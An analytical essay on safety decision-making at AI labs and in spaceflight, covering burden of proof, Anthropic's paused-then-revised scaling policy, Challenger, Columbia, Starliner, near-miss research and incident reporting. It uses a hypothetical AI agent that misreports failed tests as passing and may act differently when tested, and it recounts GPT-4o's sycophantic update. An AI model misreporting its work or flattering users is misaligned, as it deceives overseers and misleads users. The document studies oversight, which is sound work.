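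If the six weeks go into better security, the delay should be judged by whether the weights are harder to steal in January than they were in November. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* that the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress. If Anthropic publishes what it fixed or extends the delay, its staff will have evidence that a date can move for safety and that moving it achieves something. If training starts in January with no evidence of improvement, they may conclude that safety delays are only symbolic. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post already suspects that the company would have had a gap between training runs anyway.

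A small step can also be practice for a larger one. Lifland, who wants a far longer slowdown, welcomes the 14-day wait partly for this reason. A company that has waited several times will know which teams the wait holds up and how people try to get round it. But a small step becomes a token gesture when people treat it as enough. Amodei guarded against this by calling the wait a "first small step", though he didn't say how large a step would match the danger. In the invented example, holding the release for two days would build efficacy if someone used the time to trace the three false reports. Otherwise it would only let the manager feel that the lab had responded.

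### When pessimism is accurate

Speakers who know that hopeless messages can lead to inaction may be tempted to make a warning more hopeful than the evidence justifies. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), calls the belief that doom is inevitable both false and self-fulfilling. It is plausibly self-fulfilling, since people who expect to fail may not try. But people can think a risk is high without believing disaster is inevitable. Somebody who thinks a pause would reduce the risk from 50 per cent to 30 has a stronger reason to act than somebody who thinks the same pause would reduce it from 3 per cent to 2.

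Some informed people are this pessimistic. Lifland doesn't believe researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligent AI with high confidence. He argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and therefore probably an agreement with China. According to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. If they are right, a gentler warning would lead labs to choose remedies that are too small. Lifland's pessimism about short delays leads him to propose an immediate pause and negotiations.

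False hope has the same problem in a release review. If the evaluator says a patch will probably fix the false reports, without believing it, the manager's sense of efficacy rises, and he or she acts by installing the patch and shipping. Witte's model concerns how effective people think a remedy is, and a persuasive speaker can strengthen that belief without improving the remedy.

Someone giving an accurate warning can admit that nobody knows the solution and still suggest something to do. The evaluator could say, "I don't know how to train this habit out of the agent, and I doubt we'll find out in nine days. We can stop using its reports in safety work today." The manager can take that step even if every competitor ships first.

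## Who has to prove what when a team decides whether to proceed

Even if the lab takes the agent off safety work, it still has to decide whether to release it. Suppose the lab has a rule against shipping an agent that misreports its tests in more than 1 per cent of runs. Three false reports in 400 runs are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.15 to 2.2 per cent, so nobody can show whether the agent is over or under the limit. The lab therefore ships if the evaluators have to prove that the agent is unsafe, and waits if the release team has to prove that it is safe.

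The burden of proof determines which side loses when the evidence is inconclusive. Everyone in a courtroom knows which side has it, but people in engineering meetings rarely mention it. A manager can reverse it just by asking, "Can you show me this will fail?" There is nearly always little data on a new technology, so asking this can decide the outcome before anyone looks at the logs.

### How much a clean test proves

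Suppose the engineers patch the test software and the evaluators do another 400 runs, this time with no false reports. If the agent misreports with probability p in each run, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 per cent. It is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

For 400 clean runs the bound is about 0.75 per cent, the same rate the evaluators measured before the patch. The second test is therefore only weak evidence that anything has changed. If the patch did nothing, and the two tests produced three false reports between them, all three would fall in the first test about one time in eight. If the true rate before the patch was 0.15 per cent, an unrepaired agent would complete the second test without a false report more than half the time.

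To show that an agent misreports at a lower rate, such as less than once in 100,000 runs, the evaluators would need about 300,000 runs without a false report, 750 times as many as they did. A single false report would raise the total to about 474,000. The formula also assumes that the test runs are independent and resemble real use, which may not hold if the agent can tell when someone is testing it.

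A release team that must prove a very low fault rate can't do it with nine days of testing alone. An evaluator who must prove the danger would usually fail too, because a fault that occurs once in 100,000 runs would show up in only about one in 250 tests of this size.

### What a precaution is worth

A team can avoid some of this by asking whether a precaution is worth its cost. If p is the probability of a loss, L is its size and C is the cost of a precaution that would prevent it, the precaution is worthwhile when p × L exceeds C. The American judge Learned Hand used this comparison in 1947 to decide whether the owner of a runaway barge had been negligent.

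Suppose holding the release for two weeks would cost the lab $4 million, and a serious failure after launch would cost $500 million. Waiting and shipping then have the same expected cost when the chance of failure is 0.8 per cent. A manager who puts that chance at 2 per cent expects to lose $10 million by shipping and should wait, while one who puts it at 0.2 per cent expects to lose $1 million and should ship. If two weeks of work would find and fix the problem only half the time, the break-even chance rises to 1.6 per cent.

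Here p is the chance that releasing the agent leads to the loss, whereas 0.75 per cent is the share of runs with a false report. At 10,000 runs a day, the agent would produce false reports every day, most of them harmless. Estimating p from that share takes judgement, but the manager only has to decide whether p is above or below 0.8 per cent. A manager who waits for proof that failure is more likely than not is using a limit of 50 per cent, which would make sense here only if the loss were under $8 million.

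For a catastrophe that would cost $100 billion, the break-even probability falls to one in 25,000, and nobody has the data to show that an AI system's risk is below that. If L, the loss from the catastrophe, is large enough, any danger someone can imagine would stop any project. Counting the losses from waiting, including the possibility that a more careless competitor gets ahead, partly addresses this problem. But the rule still becomes less useful as L grows, because the decision comes to depend on a tiny probability that people are guessing.

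### Challenger: a doubt without a number

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA by teleconference not to launch Challenger the next morning. Rubber O-rings sealed the boosters' joints, and the engineers feared that cold would make the rings too stiff to seal. No shuttle had flown with its joints colder than 53°F (12°C), and the overnight forecast was well below freezing.

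Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, told the presidential commission on the Challenger accident that the engineers had to prove beyond doubt that it was unsafe to launch, the reverse of the usual practice. On a call the night before the launch, others asked him to quantify his concern, and he said he couldn't. He knew only that the cold was "away from goodness in the current data base". Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule at the last minute, after 24 flights without one. Thiokol's managers left the call to confer, and one of them told the head of engineering to put on his management hat. They then recommended launching. Challenger broke up 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people aboard.

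Asking for numbers was reasonable, and a partial answer existed. That night the participants compared only the flights with O-ring damage, one of which was at 75°F, so temperature seemed to matter little. The commission looked at every flight and found damage on all four at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the seven damaged flights would include all four of the coldest about once in 300 times. That figure slightly overstates the evidence, because the commission drew its line between cold and warm after the accident. The statistician Edward Tufte has argued that a better chart might have stopped the launch. Boisjoly and three co-authors replied that he had misunderstood both their argument and the data they had.

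The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that NASA and Thiokol had come to accept O-ring damage as normal over years of ordinary reviews, in which people followed the rules and the engineers themselves took part. On her account, NASA's managers held Thiokol to their usual standard of evidence, and the engineers could see that their case fell short of it. Nobody needed to decide to reverse the burden of proof, because a standard meant to catch weak arguments for launching favored launching when managers applied it to an argument for waiting. The popular story, in which reckless managers overruled engineers who knew the shuttle would fail, is too simple.

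### Columbia: no pictures without proof

In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam hit Columbia's left wing during launch. The engineers assessing the damage couldn't see it clearly on film, and staff made three separate requests for better images, which military telescopes or satellites might have provided. Managers wanted to know whether the images were a mandatory requirement. The engineers couldn't prove that they were without showing that the damage was serious, and they needed the images to do that.

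The chair of the mission management team had also said of the foam strike that "there is not much we can do about it", which is fatalism as described in the previous section. Columbia broke up on its return on 1 February, killing its crew of seven. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board later concluded that a rescue by another shuttle would have been risky but might have been possible if NASA had known of the damage early enough. The board wrote that operations "must be proved safe, rather than the other way around", and that NASA had reversed this.

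The engineers were asking for information, so they should have needed very little proof. A few pictures would have cost almost nothing compared with the loss of a shuttle and its crew, and p × L would have exceeded C even if the chance of serious damage was small and the chance of a rescue was even smaller.

### Starliner: the right decision after a bad argument

NASA officials had both accidents in mind in 2024, when Boeing's Starliner capsule ran into trouble on its first flight with astronauts. Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams launched on 5 June for a stay of 8 to 14 days at the International Space Station. As they approached the station, five thrusters failed and the capsule temporarily could not fully control its movement. The crew and controllers recovered four of the thrusters and docked. NASA and Boeing then spent the summer deciding whether Wilmore and Williams should come home in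 Starliner or wait for a SpaceX Dragon capsule.

Tests suggested that a Teflon part swelled in the heat and blocked the thrusters' propellant. But engineers couldn't say how much the crew could use the thrusters on the way home before they failed again, according to The Space Review's *Whither Starliner?* (2024). On 24 August NASA chose to bring the capsule back empty. A different kind of thruster failed during the descent, and Starliner landed safely on the backup. Anyone aboard would have died if the backup had failed too, according to NASA's February 2026 investigation report.

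The astronauts stayed off the capsule because nobody could show that it was safe, so the burden of proof seems to have been where the Columbia board wanted it. That was the first conclusion of the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel's *Annual Report 2024* (2025), which praised NASA for requiring proof of safety instead of making dissenters prove the danger. The panel advises NASA and Congress, and had sat in on some of the reviews.

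NASA's investigators interviewed 66 people. According to The Space Review's *We failed them*, they found that some of those involved felt NASA had to show the Starliner capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to prove it safe. *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure* (Roberto, 2026) reproduces a passage on how this happened. According to the passage, leaders at Boeing and in NASA's Commercial Crew Program, which managed the contract, kept signalling that they accepted the risk and were ready to undock while others still had questions about the thrusters. People concluded that the leaders had made up their minds before hearing everyone, and some stopped contributing. They stayed silent more because speaking up seemed futile than because they were afraid. One interviewee recalled colleagues saying, "Why bother? He's driving in one direction and that's what he wants."

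Some interviewees traced the attitude to managers' years on the shuttle program. A damaged shuttle in orbit often had no alternative way to bring its crew home, so accepting the risk of return could seem the only real choice. Starliner's crew could wait and return on a Dragon capsule, with relatively minor drawbacks. The advisory panel pointed out that the parts of the test that needed astronauts were complete once Starliner docked. The main drawbacks of waiting were a much longer stay in orbit and the need for two seats on the next Dragon, which NASA freed by taking two other astronauts off the flight.

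The panel later became more critical. In *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously*, Clark (2025) reports that one member, the former astronaut Charlie Precourt, attributed the confusion to many people believing that their instructions were to "work toward proving the Starliner is safe for crew return". Precourt thought NASA should have declared the capsule "no-go" for the crew, with another spacecraft as the main plan, unless engineers learned how to keep the failures from recurring. Both approaches require proof of safety, which may be why observers disagreed about where the burden lay. But under the first, people set out to show that the capsule is safe, and the instructions don't specify what happens if they can't.

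People also remembered the meetings differently. In September 2024 Steve Stich, who managed the Commercial Crew Program, described a "tense technical discussion" without yelling or screaming. Witnesses told investigators there was yelling, and one said it was probably the ugliest environment they had ever been in. The mission management meetings had no published agenda, so people felt they had to attend every one in case that meeting decided how the crew would return. Technical teams said they had too little time to study the data between meetings.

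NASA's safety chief, Russ DeLoach, said that summer that he was concentrating on preventing organisational silence. He recalled that officials had asked people whether they had all the data they needed for a good decision, and most had said they needed more work. That question helped because an engineer can answer no without proving that anything is dangerous. But station managers, flight operations staff and the engineers who check programmes independently felt that the Commercial Crew Program undervalued or ignored their views. Intervention through NASA's governance process was needed to ensure that the extra analysis happened before the final decision.

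According to the passage in Roberto's article, discussion improved later in the mission, after key people on Boeing's team changed and NASA's senior leaders recognised they should have done more to get the two sides to treat each other respectfully. The teams then talked more productively about the thruster tests at White Sands in New Mexico. They also had more results to discuss by then, which may partly explain the improvement. The investigators thought earlier intervention would have prevented some of the conflict and delay.

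### Starliner before the launch

The burden of proof was misplaced long before the capsule flew with a crew. Thrusters had failed on both earlier test flights, and tests before the first flight had shown that heat could push the thrusters beyond the limits for which Boeing had qualified them. NASA accepted the risk for the crewed flight without resolving these problems. In *Message from Jared Isaacman*, Isaacman (2026) tells NASA's staff that investigations of the earlier flights often stopped at the immediate cause or accepted a failure as an "unexplained anomaly". Experiments on near misses have found that people can come to see an unexplained failure that did no harm as evidence of safety.

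The programme was also usually close to a deadline, spending 41 months of the five years before the crewed launch within six months of a scheduled launch date. NASA also wanted two companies able to carry astronauts, so that it could still reach the station if one had to stop flying. It acknowledged letting this goal influence engineering and operational decisions.

Isaacman, who became NASA's administrator in December 2025, classified the flight as a Type A mishap, the agency's most serious category. Challenger and Columbia are in the same category, but SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026) reports that he was careful not to compare the flight to them. The classification reflected costs of about $200 million and what could have happened if the capsule had failed to dock. Declaring a mishap in June 2024 would have put NASA's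 safety office in charge of the investigation and made it clearer who would decide about the return. SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit* reports that the advisory panel now wants mishap declarations to be mandatory after any event that affects the safety of a crew or spacecraft.

Isaacman also set a rule that NASA will not put astronauts on Starliner until engineers have understood and corrected the technical causes and fully qualified the propulsion system, and the agency has carried out the appropriate recommendations. NASA has kept to this rule so far, despite delays. It had hoped to fly the capsule again, without a crew, in April 2026, but in June the target date was still under review because work on the propulsion system was unfinished, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA, Boeing committed to Starliner-1 launch despite unclear timeline* (2026).

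### Managers can't stop for every doubt

Managers who overrule a warning often say that they would never launch anything if they stopped for every doubt, and they have a point. Isaacman concedes in his letter that all major aerospace programmes fly with approved departures from their requirements. The people running a project can also get more advice than they can use. SpaceQ's *Starliner report investigation reveals thruster flaws and schedule pressure* (2026) quotes the finding that NASA teams outside the Commercial Crew Program felt excluded, while those inside it felt overwhelmed by outside input.

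Suppose a lab hears 30 concerns before a release, each with a 2 per cent chance of being serious. Stopping for two weeks over each in turn would take more than a year. Ignoring them all would also be a mistake, because there is a 45 per cent chance that at least one is serious.

The lab can ask for more or less proof depending on the request. An evaluator who asks for an afternoon to read three logs should need only a reason to be curious. One who asks for a two-month delay should have to say why the danger is plausible and what finding would settle it, as in a good "Yes, if" answer. When the possible loss is irreversible and an easy alternative exists, those who want to go ahead should have to make the case. By this standard, the managers' defence is weak for Columbia, where engineers wanted pictures, and for Starliner, where another capsule was available. It is a little stronger for Challenger,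 because a minimum launch temperature of 53°F would also have restricted later winter launches, but NASA could have postponed that one launch and argued about the limit afterwards.

### The GPT-4o update that "felt" slightly off

AI labs have already faced a small version of this problem. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company decided whether to release an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The results looked good in automated tests and in A/B tests, in which OpenAI measured the reactions of a small number of users who tried the model. But some of the expert testers who talk to each new model said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

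OpenAI had to decide whether a few people's impressions were reason enough to hold back an update with good metrics, and it launched the update. The model turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company finished the rollout on a Friday, saw by Sunday that something was wrong, and began restoring the old version on Monday.

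Like Boisjoly, the testers sensed that something was wrong but could not quantify it. The numbers favoring launch were also less relevant than they looked, because OpenAI's launch process had no test for sycophancy and passing other tests provided no data on it. The A/B tests may even have counted the fault as a strength, since people often like a model that agrees with them. OpenAI suspects that a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings helped cause the problem.

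Hindsight makes the decision look easier than it was. The testers hadn't named sycophancy, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style. OpenAI doesn't say how often testers have felt uneasy about an update that then caused no trouble. However, the company could have delayed the launch for a few days, without cancelling it, to ask the testers for examples and check whether those examples had something in common. A routine update could probably have waited that long.

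OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also committed to explicitly approving a model's behaviour before each launch, and to blocking a launch over qualitative evidence even when A/B tests look good. In principle, a tester no longer needs quantitative evidence to stop a release. The company still has to decide how much concern is enough to block a launch, and must do so as the launch date approaches.

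### Limits set before anyone knows which release they will stop

Mulloy's complaint about a new rule on the eve of a launch is a good argument for writing the rule earlier. Several AI companies have tried this with frontier safety frameworks, documents that set out in advance the safeguards each dangerous capability would require. Anthropic published one of the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the policy defined levels of capability and the protections each would need, and Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the protections in place before reaching the next level.

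People who set a limit months ahead don't know whose release it will delay, so they have less reason to make it convenient. When the deadline comes, the team only has to argue about whether the model has crossed the limit. In the invented example, the lab should also have specified what happens when the evidence is unclear, with a rule such as "we don't ship unless testing shows, with 95 per cent confidence, that the rate is below 1 per cent". No false reports in 400 runs would meet that standard, but three would not. The release manager could still argue that the test software caused all three, but would have to show it.

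A limit works only for hazards that someone thought of, and OpenAI had no limit for sycophancy. A limit also works only while the company keeps it. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic published version 3.0 of its policy, which removed the commitment to pause. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which the company had to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures couldn't keep up. The company replaced that trigger with what Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes as more flexible responses. The new policy includes a safety roadmap, regular risk reports and some outside review.

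Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) also reports that the company said the industry had not reached the consensus on risks it had hoped for. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* quotes a statement to Business Insider in which Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

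Under the old policy, Anthropic had to stop unless it could show that its protections were adequate. But if a pause can make the world less safe, someone who wants one must also show that it would do more good than harm, given what competitors are likely to do. That is much harder than showing that a safeguard is missing, and the evidence about competitors will usually be limited.

Zvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider any lab's safety commitments worthless. The second view goes too far. Anthropic announced the change publicly, which is better than keeping the promise on paper and making an exception just before a release. Even without the commitment, it has since delayed its next model's pretraining by at least six weeks, as Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the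 Frontier, Part 2*. But the company can make a voluntary delay as short as it likes, and its engineers can't cite a rule if they think the delay should be longer.

The February change shows that people who find a voluntary limit too burdensome can argue for changing the policy instead of the release date. The changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more versions between April and July. Revising a limit can be reasonable, since one written in 2023 may be badly wrong by 2026. It would be safer if anyone revising a limit had to do so well before any model came near it and publish their reasons.

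A legal limit would address Anthropic's objection more directly, because competitors under the same law would have to stop at the same point. Developers outside the law's reach could still go ahead, so part of the objection would remain. GovAI notes that company frameworks have already been a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union.

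## How near misses and incident reports are described, and whether repairs follow

Labs usually discover the hazards missing from their written limits only when something goes wrong. The least harmful way to learn about them is from a near miss, which could have caused serious harm but did not, partly by chance. But people often mistake a near miss for a success, and even when they recognise one, they can write it up in a way that leads to a useless repair.

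### Why a lucky escape looks like a success

Dillon and Tinsley, of Georgetown University, have run many of the experiments on this mistake. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* (2008), they asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a fictional manager of an unmanned space mission. Pressed for time, the manager had skipped a peer review and not investigated a possible design flaw. In one version, the mission succeeded. In another, the flaw caused trouble, but the spacecraft kept working because the sun happened to be in the right place. In the third, the flaw ended the mission. Participants rated the lucky manager much like the successful one, and both differently from the manager whose mission failed, although all three had made the same decisions.

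In later experiments, Dillon and Tinsley had participants run a simulated Mars rover day by day. Everyone saw the same figures for how often its wheels failed, but some participants also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. Those who read it made riskier choices.

The risk consultant Peter Sandman argues in *What Kind of Near-miss Was Ebola?* (2014) that feeling safer after a near miss can be reasonable. If a tank has almost exploded hundreds of times without exploding, someone who doesn't know how often near misses lead to explosions can fairly conclude that the safeguards work. Safety professionals believe they do know how often, so to them more near misses mean more danger. A safety engineer can therefore describe a near miss as a warning while the rest of the team takes it as good news.

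For rare and very serious accidents, though, a record without harm is weak evidence, like a short clean test. Even if one false test report in 1,000 caused serious damage, 100 in a row would probably cause none. The lab would also have to be sure that it would have noticed any damage. Dillon and Tinsley considered whether their participants were reasoning as Sandman describes, and concluded that they were not. Participants felt less at risk after a near miss, but did not necessarily think that a failure had become less likely.

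Hospital staff seem to recognise luck better when they can compare cases. Kundu, Jung and colleagues (2019), in *Psychological safety and near miss events in radiation oncology*, surveyed 95 members of a department where patients with pacemakers need clearance from a heart specialist before radiation. In one scenario, harm was avoided only because the patient happened not to have a pacemaker. Staff rated this case 2.3 out of 7 for success, compared with 6.4 for a case in which a routine check prevented harm. They saw all the scenarios together, whereas each of Dillon and Tinsley's participants judged only one outcome, which may explain why the hospital staff were less likely to mistake luck for success.

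Recognising a near miss did not guarantee a report. On a scale from 1 to 7, staff rated the likelihood that colleagues would report an incident at 4.6 when the patient had no pacemaker, 6.1 when a patient with a pacemaker received radiation without ill effects, and 6.5 when the patient's heartbeat became irregular. Psychological safety predicted how likely people were to report the cases closest to harm, but not the case in which the patient had no pacemaker. Only 15 per cent of staff said they would mind if someone reported an incident about them, yet 45 per cent assumed that others would mind. Publishing those two figures within a team might persuade some people to report.

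### A disaster that almost happened

How a near miss is described affects what people do next. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) ran experiments about evacuating a home before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season, and drilling for oil in deep water. People who interpreted an earlier near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the next danger and took more risk. Interpreting it as a disaster that almost happened countered this effect. The pattern held among people with different amounts of expertise. Newswise reports that in an earlier study by the same three researchers, both professional risk experts and members of the public became less cautious after a near miss.

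Describing a near miss as a disaster that "almost happened" may only undo the false reassurance a near miss can give. According to Sandman, people who hear about a near miss that stresses their vulnerability take about as many precautions as people who hear about no near miss. Dillon and Tinsley (2015), in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, found something similar with hurricanes. People who learned of an earlier near miss with no damage were less likely to protect themselves than people who learned of one with conspicuous damage or of none. Learning of the harmless near miss made people more optimistic but didn't change their general willingness to take risks.

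Suppose engineers at the lab already use the agent internally, and it reports that a failed security test has passed. One of them happens to rerun the test and finds the failure. The lab could record this as "Review caught a failed security test before release," or as "The agent hid a failed security test, and we found out only because someone happened to rerun it." The second version shows how close the lab came to releasing the fault. If engineers rerun one test in ten at random, they miss about nine false reports on average for each one they catch, and the record should include this estimate. An estimate based on a single catch is very rough, but it gives the manager a reason to look for other false reports.

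Managers can also make near misses easier to recognise. *Organizational Correctives for Improving Recognition of Near-Miss Events*, a later study by the same group, used a database of anomaly reports from unmanned NASA missions. Reports of near misses were more common where the organisation emphasised safety and on projects with more at stake, and the two factors interacted. More reports could mean that more had gone wrong, as in Edmondson's hospital study. But in follow-up laboratory experiments, both factors also made people better at telling near misses from successes. Dillon, Tinsley and Rogers (2014) found in *Using organizational messages to improve the recognition of near-miss events on projects* that subtle reminders of accountability, the project's significance and the need to avoid risk made business students and NASA managers examine near misses more critically.

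Even organisations that are good at learning struggle with unfamiliar hazards. A study of 64 American airlines from 1990 to 2007, described by Newswise, found that they ignored many minor near misses. Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder* reports that airlines learned from a near miss when it fitted a recognised category that had already caused accidents. In March 2000, the pilots of Southwest flight 1455 used a steep, fast approach that had worked before, and the plane ran off the end of a short runway in Burbank, through a metal fence and across a street. An AI lab has few categories with a history of accidents, and the catastrophes its staff fear most have no such history, so they would need to investigate some near misses that resemble nothing on record.

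### One dropped tool, three reports

Heraghty, Dekker and Rae (2018), in *Accident Report Interpretation*, tested how the way an incident report is written affects the remedies people choose. They used a real near miss on a construction site, where a worker knocked a 3.8 kg tool through a gap in scaffolding. The tool fell 16 metres and landed about three metres from another crew.

The study randomly gave each of 93 staff at construction companies one of three reports and asked them for three corrective actions. The first was the company's own report, with identifying details removed. It told a single story and pointed out that the workers had brought straps for their tools but not used them. The second examined what had gone well and badly with the briefing, staffing, equipment, workplace and task. The third reproduced the accounts of the people involved and listed the constraints they described.

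| Report | Proposed remedies aimed at people | Proposals to punish someone |
|---|---|---|
| Single story | 27.6% | 4 |
| Analysis of the system | 8.0% | 0 |
| Accounts of those involved | 5.2% | 0 |

One reader of the company's report proposed the "immediate dismissal of mechanical crew". A reader of the workers' accounts noticed that both men expected the company to use their risk-assessment form against them if anything went wrong. The company's report had cited that form as evidence against them, because the form listed precautions they then failed to take.

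The experiment can't show that style alone made the difference, since the second and third reports also contained facts that the first left out. Heraghty and colleagues acknowledge this, and argue that writing a single story encourages an author to leave out whatever doesn't fit. The statistical test treated nearly 300 recommendations as independent although they came from 93 people, which probably makes the result look more certain than it is. Still, the gap is large, and an investigator could reasonably collect everyone's account before settling on one story. As Hollnagel and Macleod (2019) argue in *The imperfections of accident analysis*, choosing a cause is a social process that can never be completely free of bias.

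### Why pilots send reports to NASA

Many near misses never reach an investigator. Before TWA 514 hit a mountain near Washington in December 1974, a United crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding about when they could descend. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. After the investigation exposed this failure to share information, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, set up what became the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

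Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew who report what went wrong to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), including their own mistakes, receive some protection from punishment. AOPA's *NASA ASRS Reports*, a guide from an American pilots' association, explains that pilots often file to obtain a waiver of penalties. A pilot has to file within ten days, the violation has to be inadvertent, and the waiver doesn't cover crimes or accidents. If the waiver applies, the FAA can still find from other evidence that the pilot broke a rule, but it doesn't fine the pilot or suspend the licence.

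Confidentiality protects people from their employers and colleagues as well as from the FAA. An analyst removes anything that could identify the reporter but keeps the details of the event. NASA's *The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems* argues that the best way to learn why people did something is to ask them, and that they will usually answer if they have this protection.

NASA runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System because it has no power to punish pilots. The FAA had launched a reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were not satisfied with a promise of leniency from the regulator that could take away their licences. NASA (2021) lists independence among the system's principles because it builds trust. In an AI lab, a reporting form that goes to the release manager's department would lack this independence, even if the manager sincerely promised not to retaliate.

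The system now receives more than 10,000 reports in a typical month and has received over 2.3 million in total, according to NASA's *CALLBACK* newsletter. But a count of voluntary reports doesn't measure how often something happens, partly because a pilot who fears a penalty has an extra reason to file. A falling count is also hard to interpret. When reports to a programme for charter operators fell in 2025, the foundation that runs it suggested that seasonal changes, better compliance or training might explain the drop, but warned that employees might be taking part less (AIN, 2025).

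### From a pile of reports to a repair

After people submit reports, someone has to decide which ones deserve attention, find the cause of each problem, get it repaired, and tell whoever reported it. NASA's analysts screen every report and have sent more than 8,150 safety alerts to organisations that could act, about one for every 280 reports. Many of the other reports go into a database and contribute to published lessons. NASA can't order repairs, so whether an alert leads to one depends on the organisation that receives it.

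Hospitals adopted incident reporting partly because it had worked in aviation, but they have often failed to act on the reports. In 2012 the inspector general of the US health department traced 293 cases in which hospital care had harmed patients. Staff had reported 40 of them. Hospitals investigated 28 and changed a policy or practice after only 5, fewer than 2 per cent of the 293. Underreporting was the largest gap, but most of the reported cases also led to no change. Carl Macrae argued in *The problem with incident reporting* (2016) that healthcare had copied the collection of reports more closely than the investigation that makes them useful.

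When hospitals do act, they tend to choose weak remedies. *RCA²* (2015), a guide from the US National Patient Safety Foundation, ranks changes that make an error difficult or impossible above those that rely on people to remember something. The table below follows that ranking, and its last column applies it to the invented example.

| Strength | Typical hospital remedy | Remedy for the false test reports |
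|---|---|---|
| Stronger | A connector that fits only the correct tube | The test software sends results straight to the release system, where the agent can't change them |
| Intermediate | A checklist, or a lighter workload | A program compares each of the agent's reports with the test log and flags differences |
| Weaker | A new policy, a warning or retraining | A message reminds engineers to read the agent's reports carefully |

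In *Our current approach to root cause analysis*, Kellogg and colleagues (2017) examined 302 investigations at an American academic hospital. Of the 731 proposed solutions, 20 per cent were training, the most common type, and 15 per cent reinforced existing policy. The same kinds of event kept happening despite repeated investigations. Of 1,137 recommendations from hospitals in the Australian state of Victoria, Hibbert and colleagues (2018) rated 8 per cent as strong and 48 per cent as weak.

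Retraining is popular because a ward can arrange it within a month and mark the recommendation complete, while redesigning equipment may need money and a supplier's help. The investigators may also have no authority over the budget or the supplier. An AI lab could have the same difficulty if its evaluators can send a reminder themselves but need another team to change the release system.

The ranking rests more on engineering judgement than on trials that compare remedies. Liberati, Peerally and Dixon-Woods (2018) studied how well the ranking suited British hospitals, and argued that controls ranked as weak can still be valuable there. A strong remedy can also solve too narrow a problem. For example, sending test results straight to the release system would protect the release decision, but not the lab's other uses of the agent's reports.

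People also need to know what happened to the reports they submit. The Railway Association of Canada's *Shared Lessons about Near Miss Reporting Across Industries* (2023) recommends newsletters that share what a company has learned, an easy form, and less blame. Without feedback, employees have good reason to conclude that reporting is futile. The feedback should cover results as well as completed tasks. CIMSEC's *We are at Risk of Forgetting the Lessons of the 2017 Collisions*, a letter about two US Navy collisions that killed 17 sailors, argues that the Navy should ask whether its reforms worked, not only whether it finished them. For the false reports, the lab could test again a month after the repair and have someone outside the repair team check the logs.

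### Blameless reviews and responsibility

Software companies have dealt with fear of blame by changing how they investigate failures. John Allspaw, then at the online marketplace Etsy, described the method in *Blameless PostMortems and a Just Culture* (2012). Engineers explain what they did, saw and expected, without fear of punishment. Reviewers assume that the engineers' actions made sense to them at the time and try to find out why. For instance, an engineer may have deleted a database because two screens looked almost identical, and firing that engineer would not fix the screens.

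Critics of the no-blame approach object that it may leave nobody responsible. If reviews attribute every mistake to "the system", a careless engineer has no reason to improve. Senior people may benefit even more, because a director's decision to cut the testing team can appear in the review as a "resource gap", with no mention of the decision. Robert Wachter and Peter Pronovost made a version of this objection in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2009. They supported a no-blame approach to most errors, but argued that hospitals should penalise doctors who repeatedly ignore well-established rules such as washing their hands.

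James Reason, the psychologist who described accidents as holes lining up in successive layers of defence, wanted organisations to encourage honest reports of mistakes while still holding people accountable for their actions, according to The Mobility Forum's *Why Are Aviation Safety Action Program Submissions Declining?* (2026). One test he recommended was whether someone else with the same training might have done the same thing in the same situation. If so, punishing the individual will achieve little. A physicist at a Texas cancer centre told Applied Radiation Oncology's *Safety stance* that a safety culture is "neither a blame culture nor a blame-free culture, but an accountable culture".

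Part of the objection comes from confusing responsibility for a mistake with responsibility for its repair. Google's *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016), which helped spread blameless reviews, includes a sample review that gives each action an owner and a tracking number. A particular person has to finish each repair, even though nobody needs to confess to causing the outage. Assigning repairs doesn't address the director who cut the testing team, but a review can do that by recording the decision, who made it and what they knew at the time, as it would for any engineer.

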